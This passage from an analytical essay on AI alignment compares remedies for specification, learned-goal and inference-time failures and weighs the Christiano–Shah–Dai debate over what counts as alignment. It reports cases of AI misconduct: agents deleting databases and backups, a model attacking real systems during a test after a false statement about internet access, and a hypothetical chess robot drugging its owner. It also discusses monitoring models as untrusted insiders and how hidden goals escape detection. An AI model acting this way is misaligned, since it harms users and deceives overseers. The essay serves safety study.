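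Ensembling can have the same drawback on a smaller scale, because a majority vote removes random errors that might have made a harmful plan fail. Shields and backups avoid this drawback because they don't make the system better at pursuing its goal.

Limited capability is already an important part of the case that current models are safe. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic begins its main argument about misalignment with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling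 out misalignment".

The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. An earlier review by METR (2025) also agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because of that model's limited capabilities. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this kind of argument must be made again for each new model and will eventually stop working. Every gain in capability that prevents planning errors brings that point closer, unless evidence about the models' goals or the strength of the safeguards also improves.

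Hägele and colleagues argue that if capable systems mostly fail inconsistently, research on reward hacking and misspecified training goals becomes more important relative to research on constraining a perfect optimiser. This conclusion depends on their disputed evidence about how failures vary. It also concerns only the remaining systematic errors, so an agent that has the right goal but acts inconsistently would still need checks and backups.

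In the table below, "helps" means that a remedy usually reduces the harm from that kind of failure, and "harms" means that the remedy can increase that harm. These ratings are judgements about typical cases. Remedies that correct the goal or improve the system's reasoning affect the three kinds of failure differently, while those that block or undo actions mostly help with all three.

| Remedy | Specification error | Learned-goal error | Inference-time failure |
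|---|---|---|---|
| Better feedback and clearer instructions | Helps: corrects the target | Neutral: the feedback in training was already right | Helps: leaves less for the system to infer |
| More varied training | Neutral: applies the same wrong reward to more situations | Helps: separates the intended goal from its rivals | Helps: gives practice with unusual cases |
| Auditing goals and reading internal activity | Helps: may show that the system learned to exploit the reward | Helps: may reveal the wrong goal before it causes harm | Neutral: there is no wrong goal to find |
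| Greater capability | Harms: the system exploits the flaw more effectively | Harms: the system pursues the wrong goal more effectively | Helps: reduces planning and reading errors |
| Cautious selection | Helps: avoids extreme options that a flawed score favours | Neutral: the system still chooses by its own goal | Helps: discounts estimates that are high by luck |
| Ensembling | Harms: removes slips but keeps the wrong target | Harms: removes slips that might have spoiled the plan | Helps: reduces errors that vary between runs |
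| Independent verification | Neutral: the verifier usually checks against the same specification | Helps: compares the result with a sound specification | Helps: catches errors that the verifier doesn't share |
| Shields and automatic checks | Helps: block listed harms even if the reward favours them | Helps: block the action, though the system may look for a way round | Helps: block the action, and the system has no reason to resist |
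| Limited permissions | Helps: put some harmful options out of reach | Helps: restrict what the wrong goal can affect | Helps: restrict what a slip can affect |
| Human confirmation | Helps: a person may notice an unwanted result | Helps: but only if the request shows what the action will do | Helps: catches some errors while the person is still paying attention |
| Backups and rollback | Helps: restore what was lost | Helps: if the system can't reach the copies | Helps: turn a permanent error into a temporary one |
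| Staged deployment | Helps: exposes the flaw while little is at stake | Neutral: early stages may lack the situations that reveal the goal | Helps: exposes frequent errors while little is at stake |

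## Are inference-time failures alignment failures at all?

The assistant that deleted the wrong folder was trying to do what its user wanted, but the user still lost the contracts. Researchers who use "alignment" for the effects of a system's actions would call this an alignment failure, while those who use it for what the system is trying to do would not. The dispute is partly about what the word means, but the two sides also disagree about how likely a system with the right goal is to cause a catastrophe.

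### Reasons to leave them out

Christiano's 2018 definition compares an AI system to a human assistant who is trying hard to help. Suppose the assistant thinks their employer likes apples and buys some, but the employer prefers oranges. Christiano still calls this aligned behaviour, because the assistant is only wrong about what the employer wants.

One reason to define alignment this narrowly is that a broad definition covers too much. If alignment includes everything that helps AI turn out well, almost any improvement in capability counts as alignment research, because systems that predict the world more accurately usually achieve better results. Christiano considered such a broad definition useless.

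Christiano also wrote that the excluded problems were much less urgent and probably needed very different techniques, but withdrew that sentence in the discussion that followed. Christiano said that it was bad to set research priorities implicitly through a definition, and that it wasn't obvious that alignment should come first. The remaining argument is that these are different problems, and that people need separate names for them to compare their importance.

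Rohin Shah defended the claim about urgency. Shah divided the task of building AI that does what people want into giving it the right motivation and making it competent. A well-motivated system could still make mistakes, but Shah thought that these were much less likely to cause human extinction and that incompetence would probably lead to small problems. Shah also expected such a system to realise that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until it understood people's values better.

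Christiano (2020) argued in *Current work in AI alignment* that competence might improve with time, whereas alignment is a separate problem that will probably persist in more sophisticated systems. He also said, in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, that getting alignment as wrong as possible would be almost as bad as a barren Earth.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets mistakes aside on the grounds that a mistake alone is relatively unlikely to cause severe harm, meaning an incident that significantly harms humanity. Where people already have to defend against attackers, the same defences should also stop accidents. In other areas, such as industrial safety, testing and other precautions have made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and the paper expects them to work about as well for AI. It acknowledges that severe harm is rare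 partly because the bar for counting harm as severe is so high.

The paper also points out that misalignment, as it defines the term, is a property of the system, so examining the system is enough to assess it for specific inputs. Assessing mistakes also requires looking at where people use the system. For example, an auditor could establish that the assistant had the right goal without knowing anything about the contracts, but would need to know about them to tell how much damage a misread path might do.

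### Reasons to count them

Hubinger's impact alignment depends on a system's actions, not its motives. This is close to a broad usage in which alignment is the whole problem of developing advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes. Wei Dai, a participant in the debate over Christiano's definition, associated that usage with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. Christiano disputed this history, citing an early text from the institute that called a system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals.

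In reply to Hubinger's post, a commenter described an AI researcher who unwittingly builds a powerful misaligned AI. The researcher has good intentions and may be excellent at the job, yet the outcome could be as bad as if they had intended it. According to Hubinger's diagram, a well-intentioned agent that causes a catastrophe must lack capability robustness, but the commenter couldn't say in what sense this researcher lacked it.

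Supporters of the narrow definition accept that an aligned AI could build an unaligned one. Christiano listed this among the errors an aligned AI might make, and Shah named it as a way a well-motivated system could cause extinction. Supporters and critics disagree about how likely such errors are and what to call them.

The researcher's error is an inference-time failure only if better reasoning could have prevented it. If the researcher misread test results showing that the new system was hiding its goals, the resulting harm would be an inference loss, like the loss of the contracts. But if building the system was the best choice on the available evidence, the catastrophe was bad luck.

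Dai argued that some urgent problems don't concern motivation. A helpful AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, or sincerely offer them philosophical arguments that were persuasive but wrong. Dai also doubted that good motivation would make a system suitably cautious. To avoid high-impact actions, a system has to know which effects matter, and if it is very unsure of people's values, almost any action might seem high-impact.

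Another critic questioned the boundary. A system might infer what people want from their behaviour, but model that behaviour so poorly that it pursues something completely unrelated. It is still trying to serve them, so it may be aligned by the narrow definition, but in practice it acts like a system with a wrong goal.

The same critic described an exotic way that flawed reasoning could lead a well-motivated system to catastrophe. Shah replied that the critic had not shown that this was likely, let alone more likely than an AI pursuing a wrong goal. The critic answered that even an unlikely risk can be urgent if it would do great harm and take a long time to solve. Both points are reasonable, and the disagreement depends on probabilities that neither side could measure.

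The industrial-accident forecast gives these failures a larger role. Hägele and colleagues illustrate it with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but lets it melt down after getting distracted reading French poetry. They add that AI could still coherently pursue badly chosen goals that developers trained into it. Tech Policy Press' *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* warns that the forecast is about to enter governance discussions and needs closer scrutiny first.

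That caution is justified. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the research switches between a technical meaning of "incoherence" and the ordinary one. The distracted operator is incoherent in the ordinary sense, but the experiments measured how much of a model's error came from variation between runs. They also didn't examine a power plant's safeguards, which would have to fail for a meltdown to happen.

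*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* names two settings in which a mistake could plausibly cause severe harm. The first is the development of harmful technologies. An AI doing original research might unknowingly create something dangerous, such as "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Scientists have already warned about mirror life, but there might be no such warning about a new technology. The second is military use, where the stakes are extreme and competition may push people to deploy AI despite the risks.

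AI research seems to fit both descriptions. A powerful AI with a wrong goal is a harmful technology, and the paper warns that competitive pressure could cause a race to the bottom on safety. It also predicts that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work in AI safety. The careless researcher could then be an AI, and its mistake could produce the kind of misaligned system that the paper most aims to prevent. Remedies for misalignment would still apply to the new system, but a careless researcher might also be the one applying them.

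### Do errors disappear as systems improve?

More capable systems usually make fewer errors on a fixed task, but people also give them harder tasks. Suppose users let an agent attempt any task it has at least a 90 percent chance of completing. If the agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't repair its errors, users will give it tasks of up to about 10 steps. At 99.9 percent, the limit rises to about 105 steps. The agent now makes a tenth as many errors per step, but it still fails about one in ten of the longest tasks it is given, and each of those failures spoils more work.

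The expected harm from such errors over a year is roughly:

harm = N × n × e × c

Here N is the number of tasks, n is the number of steps in each, e is the chance that a step goes wrong and nobody repairs it in time, and c is the average harm from such an error. Progress lowers e, but it also encourages people to raise the other three. If e falls to a tenth while the total number of steps grows tenfold and the average harm doubles, the total harm doubles.

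People don't have to delegate this quickly. A hospital could demand 99.99 percent reliability before letting an agent change prescriptions, and keep that standard as the agent improved. But Hägele and colleagues expect more powerful models to take on longer and more complex tasks, which is one reason they doubt that scale alone will eliminate incoherent errors.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* challenges the assumption that capability brings reliability with it. Drawing on engineering fields where failures can kill people, it asks four things about an agent:

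- whether it behaves the same way when someone repeats a task under identical conditions
- whether it copes gradually or fails abruptly when conditions change
- whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail
- how severe its failures are, and how likely the catastrophic ones are

The paper treats all four as independent of capability and argues that developers have to evaluate them separately. For example, two agents might each complete 90 percent of their tasks. One stops and asks for help with the rest, while the other guesses and sometimes deletes the wrong files. The second is much more dangerous despite having the same success rate.

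This independence is conceptual, so it doesn't show that reliability fails to improve in practice. Studies of agents' consistency from 2026 gave mixed results.

A weaker case for excluding inference-time failures from alignment therefore remains. Errors may not disappear as capability grows, but they usually do less harm on a given task, whereas a system with a wrong goal can do more. The careless researcher is a difficult case for this argument too, because a more capable researcher can foresee more dangers but can also build more dangerous things. The risk depends on which ability grows faster.

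Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar race between AI's capabilities and society's capacity to control them. If capabilities grow faster, the gap widens, but they point out that this alone doesn't prove control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may still be more than sufficient. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can yet measure the gap.

### Would existing defences catch them?

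A defence that makes a harmful action impossible stops accidents as well as attacks, but some defences only work against deliberate harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that society also prevents deliberate harm by making it unattractive, for example through the threat of prison. Deterrence doesn't stop an agent that doesn't know it is about to cause harm. Screening for bad intentions doesn't either, since an agent with the right goal would pass.

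Broad permissions are another problem because defences that keep outsiders away don't restrain an agent that already has access. If three independent safeguards each miss 1 percent of harmful errors, only one error in a million gets past all three. But if the agent's permissions allow the same error to disable two of the safeguards, one in 100 gets through. PocketOS and Grigorev's course platform lost backups this way.

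The paper's plan for misalignment is to treat the model as an untrusted insider, with developers restricting its access and monitoring its actions. These measures would also catch many mistakes, but developers have to apply them even to agents whose goals they trust. Many users of Claude Code, for example, already let almost any command run without approval.

The paper also predicts that the potential harm from mistakes will increase significantly as AI acts more independently. An AI with access only to a hospital's digital records could miss important information that staff pass on by word of mouth. An AI that divides a problem into many parts may lose sight of the overall goal while working on one. When it combines the parts, it may overlook problems that arose within them, much as senior managers gave too little weight to engineers' concerns before the Challenger disaster.

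These are good reasons to expect more accidents, but they don't show that accidents will be severe in the paper's sense. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the path to disaster into four steps: an initial failure, its spread, the failure of barriers, and the loss of any realistic chance of recovery. They warn that evidence for one step isn't evidence for the whole path. The deleted databases show that agents can start a failure and get past barriers, but not that the damage can spread widely, and in several cases recovery worked. A stronger case for catastrophe would have to explain the missing steps, perhaps by arguing that many essential institutions will come to depend on the same model, so that a single flaw causes them all to fail together.

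The severity argument is therefore more convincing for ordinary deployments than for AI that does research or controls weapons. A team that works only on severe harm can reasonably leave most mistakes to others, but the argument doesn't justify the same choice for a software company whose worst realistic outcome may be a lost database.

### Three designs for a taxonomy

Some writers avoid the argument over the word "alignment" by saying "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" whenever the difference matters. A taxonomy still has to classify these failures. It could make them a third category of alignment failure, place competence on a separate axis beside alignment, or replace the single label with a record of causes. The table applies each design to four cases, assuming that the careless researcher misread test results and that its successor learned a wrong goal from sound training.

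| Case | Third category | Separate competence axis | Causal record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant deletes the wrong folder | Inference-time failure | Aligned, but not competent enough at reading paths | Misread path; no check before deletion; no other copy of the contracts |
| The coin agent runs past the coin | Learned-goal error | Misaligned and competent | Coin always in the same place in training; wrong goal learned |
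| An AI researcher builds a dangerous successor | Inference-time failure in the researcher, learned-goal error in the successor | Researcher aligned and mostly competent; successor misaligned and highly competent | Misread test results; wrong goal in the successor; no independent review |
| Claude Mythos 5 attacks real systems during a test | Either a learned-goal error or an inference-time failure | Uncertain on both axes | False statement about internet access; open connection; biased reading of evidence; recklessness |

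With a third category, safety teams are less likely to forget that a system with the right goal can still do harm. A team that checks only for specification errors and learned-goal errors might approve the assistant without ever asking how it handles long paths. The category also makes the team responsible for such failures. But it groups a trivial slip with a plot to deceive the developers, and it lets a company describe ordinary product improvements as progress on alignment, as Christiano feared. If each incident gets only one label, the category also hides joint causes, such as those in the Mythos 5 case.

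A separate competence axis shows how the two properties interact. One example, adapted from another comment on Hubinger's post, is a robot whose only objective is to beat its owner at chess. A weak robot plays good moves and harms nobody, so it is aligned by the standard of impact alignment. A stronger one might discover that it can win by drugging the owner's tea. A chart with two axes would show the danger in advance, because the weak robot's objective is already wrong and only its weakness makes it harmless.

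A single score on the competence axis is an average, so it can hide rare but severe failures. An agent that completes 99.9 percent of its tasks scores well even if the remaining failures destroy databases, so the axis would need separate measures of reliability and severity. The axis also recreates the problem that worried Dai, because people may assume that anything classed as a competence problem is less important or will resolve on its own.

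A causal record follows the approach of Sienicki and Sienicki, who trace how a failure begins, spreads and gets past the barriers against it. In it, investigators can list a bad prompt, a wrong goal and a missing check for the same incident without first agreeing whether it was an alignment failure. This makes it easier to see what people could fix. In the folder case, either a confirmation step or a second copy would have prevented the permanent loss, even if the assistant had still misread the path.

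However, a record with several labels per incident is harder to summarise. If 60 percent of incidents involve poor reasoning and 50 percent involve unclear instructions, some incidents involve both, and the figures don't show which problem causes more harm. The entry for the system's goal will often be uncertain, because investigators can rarely establish a goal from behaviour alone. A record also contains only incidents people have noticed, so a system that hides a wrong goal won't appear in it.
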